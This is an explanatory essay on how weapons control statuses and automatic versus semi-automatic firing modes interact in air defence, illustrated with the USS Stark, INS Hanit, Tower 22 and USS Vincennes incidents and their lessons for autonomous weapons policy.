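# Default engagement authority in automated air defence, and what its failures mean for autonomous weapons policy

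## Weapons hold, tight and free, and what the machine does if nobody acts

Default engagement authority defines what an air defence unit may fire at under its standing orders without asking anyone. These units are missile and gun batteries on land, and warships at sea, that protect troops, cities and fleets from air attack. Once an object appears on radar, a crew may have only minutes or seconds before it is too late to hit it. Referring every case up the chain of command would take too long, so commanders settle part of the decision beforehand. American commanders do this chiefly by declaring one of three weapons control statuses (weapons hold, weapons tight or weapons free), which set how sure a crew must be before it fires at an aircraft.

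Computers in a weapon system do much of the detecting, sorting and ranking of targets. The machine default is what the system does if no operator acts, and somebody has set it either to wait for a human before firing or to fire unless a human stops it. Standing orders and machine settings come from different people, often at different times, and they can conflict. Crews have shot down airliners and their own side's aircraft, and missiles have hit ships whose defences never fired. Governments writing rules for autonomous weapons face the same choice of default.

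### From a radar echo to a launch

In its field manual on air and missile defence, the U.S. Army (2020) divides an engagement into a fixed sequence. Sensors survey the airspace and detect an object, and the system then tracks it by recording its successive positions. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the doctrine that all the American services share, radar returns become a track only after a machine process or a human operator has evaluated them. The rest of the sequence therefore relies on a computer entry, with a number and an assigned type, that may describe the object incorrectly.

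The next step is to classify and identify the track, which means determining what kind of object it is (such as a fighter, an airliner, a cruise missile or a ballistic missile) and whose it is. Official usage is looser, and the Army's definition of classification includes nationality as well as type. The distinction matters because a mistake about the type of object can change the rules for firing at it.

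Identification relies heavily on IFF (identification friend or foe). The battery sends a coded radio challenge, and a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft answers it. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken and an airliner cannot answer an encrypted military challenge. Crews have other means of positive identification, which is identification from observed characteristics of the target. Somebody may see the aircraft, a sensor may recognise its type, or its pilot may report, over an authenticated radio link, a position that matches the radar contact. If all of these fail, crews use procedural identification, checking whether the aircraft is keeping to the agreed routes, heights and times. They assume that an aircraft which follows these rules is friendly,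 and they may assume that one which breaks them is hostile.

The next step, threat evaluation, is to work out what the object is heading for, and where and when it would strike. Weapons assignment then pairs the object with a suitable launcher. A person or the machine decides whether to fire, and after the launch the crew assesses the result. The number of missiles fired depends on the time available. In what the Army calls shoot-look-shoot, the crew fires once, checks, and fires again if the target survives. In a salvo, two missiles are fired almost together because there will be no time to check after the first.

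### Who holds the power to permit fire

Engagement authority is the power to order or permit fire at a target, or the level of command that holds that power. In American practice, the joint force commander, who directs all the services' forces in an operation, initially holds this authority and normally delegates it to an area air defence commander. That officer may delegate it to regional and sector commanders, and it can also be passed down to a battalion, battery, platoon or single team.

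Engagement authority is easily confused with two related powers. Identification authority lets its holder label a track friendly or hostile. Commit authority lets its holder get a weapon ready, for instance by sending a fighter to intercept an aircraft or telling a battery to track and target it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff are firm that commit authority does not imply permission to fire. They describe a commander who lets a sector commit weapons but keeps the firing decision at a higher level, so that a subordinate cannot accidentally escalate a conflict.

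The level that holds engagement authority depends a good deal on the target. In the Joint Chiefs' example, short-range units decide for themselves about cruise missiles and drones, and missile batteries decide about ballistic missiles, while authority over enemy aircraft normally stays at sector level or higher. This makes sense because a ballistic missile arrives fast, on a path that no airliner could fly, so delay is dangerous and a second opinion adds little. Aircraft usually leave more time and are much easier to mistake for one another, partly because, as the U.S. Army points out, friendly and enemy countries may fly the same type. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), which is advisory and not doctrine, follows the same principle and recommends delegation to the lowest practical level that the orders allow.

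A battery's freedom to fire also depends on how closely its headquarters controls it. Under centralised control, the usual arrangement for aircraft, the battery must ask permission to engage each target. Under decentralised control, it fires on its own judgement, within its orders, while a higher headquarters watches and intervenes by exception. A unit operates autonomously, in a sense unrelated to computers, when it has lost all voice, data link and chat communication with its headquarters. Its commander then "bears the full weight and responsibility" for firing or not firing, but still has the rules of engagement, the last directives received and the weapons control status. A default matters most in this situation because the commander cannot ask headquarters for a decision.

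### The three statuses

Under weapons hold, the most restrictive status, a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order from a proper higher authority. Under weapons tight, the normal status, it may fire only at targets positively identified as hostile. Under weapons free, the least restrictive, it may fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

All three permit or limit firing, but none orders anybody to shoot. Tight and free differ only in their treatment of unknowns, the tracks that nobody has managed to label, which are off limits under tight and permitted targets under free.

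The official definition of weapons tight does not contain the word "positively", although the usual summary does. The U.S. Army and the Joint Chiefs both write that units may fire on targets "identified as hostile in accordance with current ROE" (rules of engagement). Those rules contain hostile criteria, the conditions under which a crew may declare a track hostile. The Army's examples for aircraft are beginning an attack, appearing to be in an attack posture, or failing to provide an appropriate friendly identification code. If a commander accepts a missing code as sufficient by itself, many unknown tracks become hostile, and weapons tight comes very close to weapons free. Knowing that a battery was at weapons tight is therefore of little use without knowing which hostile criteria applied.

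The area air defence commander sets the status for a particular area and time, and can delegate that power to subordinate commanders. Different statuses can apply at once to different weapons, blocks of airspace and kinds of target. A commander might declare a weapons free zone around key government buildings while the surrounding airspace stays at tight or hold. The status for ballistic missiles may differ from the status for aircraft, so a single battery can be under hold for one and free for the other.

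American forces generally pass the weapons control status by voice and chat, not over the tactical data links that connect their computers. The status therefore reaches a person first, and if the weapon's settings should reflect it, someone has to change them.

A commander could reasonably want weapons free in the kind of attack the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe, with many enemy aircraft and cruise missiles arriving at once, some of them perhaps carrying weapons of mass destruction. The commander may then accept less certain identification, and a greater risk of hitting friendly forces, to reduce the chance that one attacker gets through. The weapons status stays the same until somebody changes it, even if the air defence warning rises from white (attack improbable) through yellow to red (attack imminent or in progress). The Joint Chiefs advise against tying any automatic action to these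 warnings, but a red warning is a reason to reconsider the status.

The joint definitions quoted here date from 2017. The Joint Chiefs issued a new edition on 6 April 2023, and the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* compares it with the Air Force's own doctrine. The wording changes it lists are small, such as "achieving" instead of "attaining" in the definition of combat identification, and none concerns the weapons control statuses. The Air Force's 2025 paper still lists weapons control status as one of three tools a commander uses to manage an air battle, along with air defence warnings and fire control orders.

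Allies do not necessarily use the same terms. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), a list of radio code words common to the American services, carries a notice that it is not synonymous with NATO's equivalent, APP-7. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that forces differ subtly in the terms they use to authorise fire, and want commanders to standardise those terms, and rehearse them if possible, before anyone has to make a firing decision.

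### Self-defence, missiles and the orders that stop fire

Rules of engagement are orders that state when and against whom a military may use force, including in self-defence. The Army treats the rules for air defence as having six parts: weapons control status, the right of self-defence, the identification criteria, the fire control orders, the level of control, and the closeness of control. What a crew may do therefore depends on more than the weapons control status.

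Self-defence is permitted under every weapons control status, including hold. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call it both a right and an obligation of unit commanders in response to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Forces should try to calm the situation if time permits, and any force they use should be proportional. The Joint Chiefs extend self-defence to other American forces in the vicinity, but the U.S. Air Force cautions that it "may or may not extend to defense of others", depending on the instructions for the operation.

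This self-defence exception is broader in practice than on paper. An air defence crew usually has to infer hostile intent from an aircraft's symbol, speed, height and heading. If those data are wrong, the crew can fire at an aircraft that threatens nobody, in the honest belief that it is defending itself, even under the most restrictive status.

Ballistic missiles have no pilot and don't answer identification challenges, so the Army wants the rules for them based on the shape of their trajectory. It notes that forces generally consider them hostile. The Joint Chiefs go further and say the rules should normally allow immediate engagement once sensors detect a cruise or ballistic missile. In a note to the definitions of tight and free, they add that any unit under direct threat from a missile may normally engage it, whatever its type and whether it comes from "friend or foe".

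Fire control orders direct or stop fire in single engagements, whereas the weapons control status sets a standing condition. "Engage" authorises an attack on a named target. "Cease engagement" and "cease fire" tell a unit to stop the firing sequence against a target, but the unit may keep tracking it, and missiles already in the air continue to the intercept. Commanders normally use cease fire to keep two weapons from attacking the same track. "Hold fire" is the emergency order to stop firing and, if technically possible, to stop missiles already in flight from hitting. Weapons hold, despite the similar name, is a standing restriction that still permits self-defence.

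The Army adds another order, "engage hold", for only two of its missile systems, Patriot (which defends against aircraft and missiles) and THAAD (which intercepts ballistic missiles). The order prevents a system in automatic mode from automatically engaging a specified target, mainly to avoid a redundant attack on one already under fire. The Army thereby acknowledges that these systems can begin an engagement without a fresh human decision.

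### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode the system recommends a target and does not fire unless an operator authorises it. In automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. The same radar, software and missiles may serve both. What differs is the meaning of silence: an operator who is distracted, unsure or absent amounts to a "no" in semi-automatic mode and a "yes" in automatic mode. (Real systems complicate the picture, and the US Navy's Aegis ships have a larger set of modes.)

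The case for automatic mode is speed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that some surface-to-air systems can detect and engage automatically in very fast-moving situations with many targets. A crew that must approve each shot may not have time to engage all of a dozen incoming missiles.

In supervisory control, a human watches an automated process and intervenes when it goes wrong, instead of performing each step. This is how a crew works when its system is in automatic mode, and the crew can prevent a wrong launch only if it notices the error in time.

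Semi-automatic mode keeps a human in the firing decision, but that person may be acting on a computer's identification that nobody has checked. The Joint Chiefs name Patriot and Aegis among the systems that can identify tracks automatically. They grant that this saves work and time, but warn of "mistaken ID and friendly fire", attacks on civilians, and enemies whom the computer labels as friends.

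Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without the checking it needs. In semi-automatic mode, this bias can reduce the operator's approval to a formality, so the system behaves much as it would in automatic mode.

Mode confusion is an operator's mistaken belief about which mode a system is in or what it will do next in that mode. An operator who believes an automatic system is semi-automatic will wait for a permission request that the system will not send.

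### One aircraft, six combinations

Suppose a battery is tracking an aircraft 40 kilometres away, flying towards it at 250 metres a second. It will be overhead in 160 seconds. The aircraft has not answered the IFF challenge, but it has attacked nobody and shows no sign that it is about to. It is a friendly fighter with a failed transponder, though nobody in the battery knows that.

Some assumptions keep the example clean. The battery holds engagement authority over aircraft, so it need not ask anyone. The computer has correctly classified the track as an aircraft. Its software treats any approaching aircraft without a valid IFF reply as a target, and nobody has entered the weapons control status into it. (A real system may well take the status into account, if somebody has set it to.)

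| Status for aircraft | Do the orders permit a shot? | Semi-automatic, nobody acts | Automatic, nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | No | No launch | Launch, against orders |
| Tight | Only if a missing IFF reply is enough to declare an aircraft hostile | No launch | Launch, within orders or against them, depending on the hostile criteria |
| Free | Yes | No launch | Launch, within orders |

The weapons control status sets what is permitted, and the mode determines what happens when nobody acts. Under these assumptions, neither affects the other.

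Under weapons hold, the two defaults match in semi-automatic mode. The system recommends the target, the operator declines, and the fighter flies on. (Had it been an enemy bomber, the crew would have held fire until the bomber showed hostile intent or an order arrived, and that might have been too late.) In automatic mode, the crew must act within the 160 seconds to obey its orders, either by putting an engage hold on the track, if the system has that function, or by leaving automatic mode. If the crew does nothing, as it properly could in semi-automatic mode, it will have broken its orders. If it also believes that the system is in semi-automatic mode, it will see no reason to hurry.

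Under weapons tight, the decision to fire depends on the criteria for declaring an aircraft hostile. If they require some further sign, such as an attack posture, a semi-automatic crew must wait. If the missing reply is enough, the operator may authorise a launch that kills a friendly pilot without breaking any rule. In automatic mode the system launches in either case, because the software applies its own criteria. Whether the launch complies with the orders then depends on how well the people who set up the software matched its criteria to the rules of engagement, possibly long before this aircraft took off. The operator is left with the difficult task of spotting a mismatch between the two sets of criteria while the aircraft approaches.

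Under weapons free the aircraft is a permitted target, since nobody has positively identified it as friendly. In semi-automatic mode the crew may fire at once, or may first use some of the 160 seconds to have a controller radio the pilot. An authenticated position report that matched the track would count as positive identification, and the aircraft would no longer be a permitted target. In automatic mode the system may launch before anyone has called the pilot. Standing orders and the machine's default now both favour firing, and the fighter survives only if someone identifies it as friendly, or stops the engagement for another reason, before the launch.

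Now change one assumption. The aircraft, its course and its silence stay the same, but the computer classifies the track as a missile.

The first column of the table no longer settles anything, because the status for aircraft may not apply to a missile. If the computer has labelled the track a ballistic missile, a different and probably looser status may apply, the battery itself probably has the authority to fire, and the hostile criteria are already almost met. If the label is some other kind of missile heading for the battery, the Joint Chiefs' note on direct threats applies under tight and free, and the right of self-defence has the same effect under hold. The missing IFF reply is no longer puzzling, since missiles do not send one. The machine default may also change if the crew has set the system to automatic for missiles and semi-automatic for aircraft.

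Even where the system still waits for approval, the operator's decision has changed, because the display now shows a missile heading for the battery, the orders allow a shot, and hesitating could get the crew killed. At weapons hold for aircraft, an operator who believed the label could authorise the launch without disobeying orders. In March 2003, an American Patriot crew shot down an RAF Tornado after the system had classified it this way, as an anti-radiation missile homing on the battery's radar.

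## USS Stark and INS Hanit: ships hit with their defences not set to fire

People can also die when a ship's defences are set not to fire by default. On the evening of 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at USS Stark, an American frigate patrolling the Persian Gulf. The crew had tracked the aircraft on radar for nine minutes before the first launch, and knew that it was Iraqi and could carry Exocets. They fired at neither the aircraft nor the missiles, and the attack killed 37 of them.

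Iran and Iraq were at war, and American warships were in the Gulf to defend states that backed Iraq, so the American crews did not think of Iraqi pilots as enemies. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association for naval officers, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 anti-ship missions in the previous nine months and struck 40 ships, none of them American warships.

### Eleven minutes on radar

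Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the Navy's formal investigation. The U.S. Navy (2018) has released his findings of fact but blacked out his opinions. The table follows his chronology, in local time, but takes the radar lock-on and some distances from the Naval Institute. Captain Glenn Brindel commanded the ship. Lieutenant Basil Moncrief was the tactical action officer, who runs the ship's defence from the operations room when the captain is elsewhere. Distances are in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each).

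| Time | The Iraqi aircraft | Aboard Stark |
|---|---|---|
| 20:15 | Heading south over the northern Gulf | Brindel visits the operations room and tells Moncrief to watch the aircraft closely |
| 20:50 | Still approaching | The technician who operates the close-in gun leaves for the toilet without telling Moncrief |
| 20:57–20:58 | 70 miles away | Brindel goes to his cabin; the ship's radar picks up the aircraft |
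| 21:02 | Its radar locks on to Stark for several seconds | A radar operator predicts that it will pass within 4 miles |
| 21:03 | 43 miles away | The operator asks to send the standard radio warning; Moncrief answers "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | Turns towards the ship at 32.5 miles | Nobody notices the turn |
| 21:07 | Fires the first missile at 22.5 miles | A lookout reports a light on the horizon; Moncrief notices the turn, orders warnings and sends for Brindel |
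| 21:08 | Fires the second missile | The first radio warning goes out; a sailor goes on deck to arm the decoy launchers |
| 21:09 | | The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later |

Only the second missile's warhead exploded, but both missiles carried about 300 pounds of unburnt propellant into the crew's sleeping quarters. Sharp found that the dud did more damage because it threw burning fuel deeper into the ship.

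The crew's electronic equipment gave no usable warning of the missiles. According to the Naval Institute, neither operator of the receiver that detects missile radars saw an alert on the screen, and the main operator had turned off the audible alarm because it sounded too often. The lookout saw a missile coming and shouted a warning over the ship's telephone circuit, but nobody passed it to Moncrief.

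By then it was probably too late. The better chance had come between 21:02 and 21:07, when the crew had the aircraft on radar and could see it closing. Moncrief and the others on watch assumed it would fly past harmlessly, as Iraqi aircraft always had, and were busy collecting data for the report they would have to file after warning it off. At 21:04 the ship's second-in-command came in to discuss administrative business, saw that Moncrief was occupied, and waited without asking what was happening. Three minutes later he was sitting at the weapons control console when an ensign needed it, and he had to be asked to move.

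### What the rules allowed

The rules of engagement gave every commander, including Stark's, the right and the responsibility to protect the ship against an attack or the imminent threat of one. They included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Short of firing, a crew was to ask an unidentified aircraft for its identity and intentions, repeat the request, warn it in prescribed words, and then do something to attract its attention. Stark's crew sent their first request after the first missile was in the air, and left out much of the prescribed wording.

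Three days earlier, the destroyer USS Coontz, part of the same force, had responded very differently to a similar approach. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, the crew radioed for identification, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear on the aircraft, put an anti-aircraft missile on the launcher rail and armed the decoys. The pilot never turned towards the ship. The incident shows that a crew could take these steps without firing on anyone, though it does not prove that they would have deterred Stark's attacker.

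The Naval Institute's essay partly defends Stark's officers on the grounds that authority "does not equal expectation." Before the attack, their superiors worried most about mines and political incidents, and shooting down an Iraqi aircraft by mistake would have been a serious political incident. Briefings may therefore have encouraged more restraint than the written rules required. This is probably partly right, though Coontz's crew had the same superiors. The briefings also described a deliberate attack on an American warship as unlikely but an indiscriminate one as a significant danger. The day before the attack, Brindel had attended an intelligence briefing on recent Iraqi attack flights.

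### How the crew had set the Phalanx

The frigate's last defence was the Phalanx, a radar-controlled gun that could fire 3,000 rounds a minute and reach about a mile, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile*. A missile that close is seconds from impact, so the gun has an automatic mode. An official told the Associated Press, for *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, that in manual mode the gun should sound an alarm when its radar tracks something but will not fire by itself. It also has a standby mode, in which it does not fire at all.

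Brindel said soon after the attack that he had kept the gun in manual and had no time to switch it to automatic. An early commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1987) called manual the correct setting under rules meant to avoid diplomatic incidents. Sharp's team found that the gun was in standby throughout the attack, though in the Naval Institute's account it was off until 21:08 and then in standby. If Brindel thought it was in manual, he was wrong about the gun's default setting on his own ship.

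Brindel and his officers also disagreed about the ship's readiness. He believed he had set "Condition III Yellow", while Moncrief and the ensign responsible for weapons control believed it was "Condition III White". According to the Naval Institute's essay, the ensign had not started up his console for Yellow because he thought the ship was at White.

Nobody can be sure that the Phalanx would have stopped the missiles in automatic mode. They arrived near the edge of the gun's arc, and the crew never turned the ship to bring them squarely into view. A wiring fault also made the gun fail one of its tests intermittently, and the crew had not fired it since 22 March. Still, the Associated Press's sources stressed that there was no evidence that it could not have fired. *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Sharp's stronger conclusion that the ship's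 combat system, properly used, could have defended the ship before it took a hit.

Sharp blamed the people in command. In passages the Naval Institute quotes from an unclassified version of the report, he wrote that Brindel "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership" and that the operations room team's readiness against air attack "had disintegrated". Brindel and Moncrief left the Navy without facing courts-martial. The evidence supports Sharp's emphasis. Stark's orders permitted self-defence, and the gun worked as set. The crew never changed the setting because many earlier flights had been harmless and they had decided this one would be too.

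### "Defend yourselves"

The Navy changed its emphasis before it changed its rules of engagement. Within days of the attack, Rear Admiral Harold Bernsen, who commanded the American force in the Gulf, said that the rules were the same but that the word to his ships was now "defend yourselves". *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (The Press, 21 May 1987) also quoted his assurance that "We are not out here to shoot down aircraft indiscriminately." The rules had changed by 12 June, when Sharp submitted his findings, which recorded that modifications had followed the attack. The released findings do not give the wording of those modifications.

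Bernsen's message mattered even while the text of the rules stayed the same, because Stark's crew had always had permission to defend themselves but had not expected to need it. The new emphasis made crews less likely to miss an attack but more likely to see one where there was none. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, operating in the Gulf under the changed rules, shot down an Iranian airliner.

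### INS Hanit: an interceptor switched off

On 14 July 2006, two days into Israel's war with Hezbollah, the Israeli corvette INS Hanit was about 15 kilometres off the coast of Lebanon. Hezbollah fired a C-802, a Chinese-made, radar-guided anti-ship missile that had come through Iran. It struck near the helicopter pad and killed four sailors.

Hanit carried several defences against anti-ship missiles. Opall-Rome reported in *Israel Navy Faults Humans, Not Technology, for Ship Attack* that the Barak interceptor missile system was in excellent condition but deactivated. The Phalanx gun, decoy launchers and electronic warfare equipment were on standby. One of the ship's radars had a fault that shortened its range, but the ship was close enough to shore for that radar to have detected the missile if the crew had been operating it properly.

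The ship's interception system could automatically engage any missile or aircraft that approached. According to an initial inquiry, which Greenberg reported in *Inquiry* a day after the attack, the navy had not activated the system because many Israeli aircraft were flying nearby. Navy sources added that they would have turned it on if they had known Hezbollah possessed missiles like the one that hit the ship.

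A later inquiry, led by Brigadier-General Nir Maor, complicated this account. Its report reached the Israeli chief of staff that autumn. According to The Jerusalem Post, the committee found that a senior officer had deactivated the Barak about an hour before the attack without telling the captain. This contradicts an early article from the U.S. Naval Institute (2006), which said the captain turned systems off because of the air activity. It also makes the navy's first explanation look less like an account of considered policy. The navy's commander, David Ben Bashat, attributed the officer's action to the general belief that there was no missile threat, and did not mention aircraft. The friendly aircraft may well have influenced the decision, but the published findings put much more weight on that belief.

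Kessner (2006), in *Committee*, reported that the usual estimate put the danger zone within six kilometres of shore, just beyond the range of an anti-tank missile the navy considered the main threat. Hanit, at 15 kilometres, therefore seemed safe. But Israeli military intelligence said it had told the navy about Hezbollah's anti-ship missiles in 2003. On the morning of the attack, one naval officer raised the possibility again on a gut feeling, and senior officers on the ship dismissed it as "imaginary and groundless".

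Ben Bashat argued that the missile would have hit even with every system working, because crews on two nearby ships had detected it and mistaken it for Israeli jets returning from Lebanon. This argument is reasonable for a system that needs an operator's approval to fire, since an operator who thinks a missile is a friendly jet will not approve a shot. It is much weaker for a Barak in automatic mode. But a crew might fear using that mode, because a system that mistook a returning jet for a missile could have killed an Israeli pilot.

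The crew had very little chance to correct the setting after launch. *Navy probe blames faulty intelligence for missile ship hit* (Globes, 2006) reports that the navy's first investigation found the operators had only 20 seconds to realise they were under attack. That investigation found no negligence and blamed the lack of intelligence. Maor's committee was harsher, and I think its later judgement is better because it rests on a longer investigation and on the discovery that nobody had told the captain about the Barak.

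The published findings identify no order that stopped Hanit's crew from shooting down a missile. An officer had turned off the ship's defensive system, and the navy had treated a lack of information about a threat as evidence that there was none. In response, the chief of staff, Dan Halutz, set a new default that commanders should plan from strict assumptions when they lack precise intelligence about the enemy.

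### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan. Early reports, including one in Air Force Times, suggested that the defenders had mistaken it for an American drone returning to base. The following week, The Intercept (2024) reported a preliminary military finding that nobody had detected the drone, probably because it flew too low. The Army's full investigation supports neither version. According to The Washington Post (2025), which obtained a heavily censored copy, the radar showed an unknown object about four minutes before the explosion, while the watch team were tracking a friendly drone on camera as it landed. The friendly drone probably distracted them, but the investigators did not find that anyone had confused the two. Crew members recalled only two objects, which they had judged to be birds or too distant to matter. Human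 judgement failed, and so did the arrangements around it. The night crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions", and nobody ordered the base to take cover. A looser firing rule would have achieved little, because Tower 22 had only electronic jammers against drones. Four months earlier, the Army's regional headquarters had refused the base's request for a system that could shoot them down.

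## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at what they took for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards their ship. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 climbing out of Bandar Abbas on a scheduled half-hour flight to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died. The Navy had already revised its rules in the Gulf to stress that ships need not wait to be shot at before firing. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, lists the attack on USS Stark among the reasons Vincennes's captain, Will Rogers, fired.

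Rogers turned the firing key himself. Some writers have still treated the 1988 shootdown as the machine's mistake, because Vincennes carried Aegis, an air defence system that can fire without human approval. Artificial Weapons' *AEGIS Combat System (AI)*, an anonymous reference page, wrongly calls it "the most studied case of autonomous weapon misidentification".

### What Aegis does, and how the crew had set it

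Aegis joins a ship's radar, computers and missile launchers into one system. Its radar can search, track and guide missiles at the same time, and the US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) puts its capacity at more than 100 targets. A group of computers called Command and Decision merges radar data, IFF replies and reports from other ships into a single file of tracks. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, describes a basic sequence in which an operator then selects a weapon.

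Crews decide beforehand how much of this work the computers will do. They enter doctrine statements, rules that describe a kind of target and an automatic action to take against it. One rule aboard Vincennes labelled unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if they were above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots (nautical miles per hour).

Firing can also be automated to different degrees. In manual mode, operators choose the target, assign a launcher and order the shot. In semi-automatic mode, the computers share this work. In fully automatic mode, which Artificial Weapons calls Auto Special, the system fires at targets that meet the crew's criteria.

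The doctrine section of the published investigation is blank, so the report does not name the mode in use on 3 July, but its account of the launch rules out automatic mode. The missile system supervisor asked the anti-air warfare coordinator to confirm the order to take the target, received confirmation aloud, and pressed a button marked "firing authorize". Rogers turned his key. The missiles may have been in a manual or a semi-automatic mode, but either required a person to act before launch. One weapon aboard was in automatic mode, a Phalanx gun of the type that Stark's crew had left in standby. It was under a "hold fire", and the airliner never came within its range.

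### The fight with the gunboats

Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, writes in *The Fog of War* that Rogers had wanted a more active role than providing air cover. That morning Rogers took Vincennes 50 miles off its assigned station to support a helicopter he had sent to watch Iranian speedboats. The commander of the destroyer squadron ordered the ship back. Then one of the speedboats fired about ten machine-gun rounds ahead of the helicopter, and Rogers turned towards the boats again at full speed.

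Rogers took Vincennes into Iranian territorial waters, against standing orders. Two boats turned towards the American ships, and he took this for the start of an attack. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the American task force in the Gulf, did not know where Vincennes was when he gave Rogers permission to open fire. The ship's guns began firing at 10:13 Iranian time, four minutes before the airliner took off.

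Seven minutes into the fight, a live round jammed in the forward gun. The crew put the rudder hard over at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the operations room, where sailors were trying to identify the airliner.

### Seven minutes from detection to impact

Flight 655 left 27 minutes late from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. American intelligence had reported F-14s moving there and had warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend. The airliner stayed within its 20-mile-wide airway, a little over three miles from the centre line. Under the task force's orders, crews labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy" until they had better information.

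The table combines the investigation's timeline with the altitudes that Aegis recorded. Times are Iranian, and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | Distance from Vincennes | Recorded altitude | Aboard Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles | 900 feet | Radar detects the aircraft; the crew label it "assumed enemy" |
| 10:19 | 40 miles | 4,000 feet | First radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 miles | 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military IFF reply and a possible F-14; the forward gun jams |
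| 10:21 | 29 miles | 7,000 feet | Rogers's air defence adviser tells Less that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 10:22 | 20 miles | 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire |
| 10:23 | 15 miles | 11,000 feet | Shortly afterwards, crew members begin reporting a descent |
| 10:24 | 10 miles | 12,950 feet | First missile launch |
| 10:24 | 8 miles | 13,500 feet | First missile hits |

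The F-14 report came from a misattributed IFF reply. Civil and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. To interrogate an aircraft, the supervisor placed a gate over its position, so that the equipment accepted replies only from that area. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the gate did not move with the aircraft and stayed over the airfield. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply, since atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day. The main Aegis computers recorded only the airliner's assigned civilian code, 6760, throughout the flight.

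According to Cox, a sailor checked the airline schedule but did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the flight had departed late. One officer stood up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it.

The crew also warned the aircraft by radio. Cox counts seven warnings on the military distress frequency and three on the international one, but none on the air traffic control frequencies that the pilot was using. The task force had briefed newly arrived ships that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military channel. On that channel, the crew first addressed an "unidentified Iranian aircraft", then an "Iranian fighter" and finally an "Iranian F-14". An airline pilot who heard the last two would have had little reason to think they were meant for him. Fogarty recommended that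 future warnings include the aircraft's IFF code, which its crew could recognise.

Rogers let the aircraft pass his 20-mile limit because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. He was occupied with the boats and relied on Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig for the air picture. Once the aircraft was inside about 15 miles, crew members reported that it was descending and gaining speed, and Lustig passed this on without checking the display in front of him. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

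### Why the crew reported a descent

There is no serious doubt that the airliner was climbing. The ship's radar and the aircraft's own altitude signals both showed a steady climb, as did the radio warnings from the ship's crew, which gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet at 10:19, 7,000 at 10:21 and 10,000 at 10:22. The sailors giving these warnings were reading out correct altitudes less than two minutes before others in the same room reported a descent.

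Rogers later offered an explanation based on track numbers, which Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, reconstructed from interviews with him. American and allied ships shared their radar tracks over a data network called Link 11, and each ship had its own block of numbers for new tracks. In Rogers's account, the confusion arose like this:

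1. Vincennes's system gave the airliner the number 4474.
2. The frigate USS Sides detected the same aircraft and reported it over the network, using a number from the wrong block. Sides briefly dropped off the network, rejoined, and reported the aircraft again as 4131.
3. The Aegis computers matched the two tracks and adopted 4131 for both. Nothing alerted the operators to the change, and 4474 became available again.
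4. More than 100 miles away, in the Gulf of Oman, the destroyer USS Spruance gave 4474 to an American A-6 attack jet, which was descending. The British ship HMS Manchester then brought that track into Vincennes's network.
5. With the airliner about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" Somebody typed the old number into a keypad instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen. The display gave the A-6's data, and the answer came back that the aircraft was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

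The ship's recordings support part of Rogers's explanation. They show that the airliner's track number changed and that an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds at 10:22. That track was 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 and 450 knots, but the airliner never exceeded 385. The match in speed is hard to dismiss as coincidence. Fogarty's finding that no "track crossover" had occurred does not rule out the theory, because it concerned two aircraft sharing the number 4131, while Rogers's explanation depends on the reuse of 4474.

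Dotterway tested the theory by comparing the recorded altitudes with 18 altitudes that crew members remembered. The recorded altitude rose in nearly a straight line over time (a correlation of +0.98), while the remembered altitudes tended to fall (−0.49). Most of the remembered altitudes were close to the recordings until about 10:22 and diverged afterwards. Dotterway concluded that some of the crew had been looking at a second aircraft, probably the A-6, and that stress mattered less than Fogarty believed.

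The test is weaker than those figures suggest. Dotterway removed remembered data points that agreed with the recordings, and some that seemed out of place, which made the rest look more like evidence of a second aircraft. The account of the question and answer also came from Rogers, who had an obvious interest in it.

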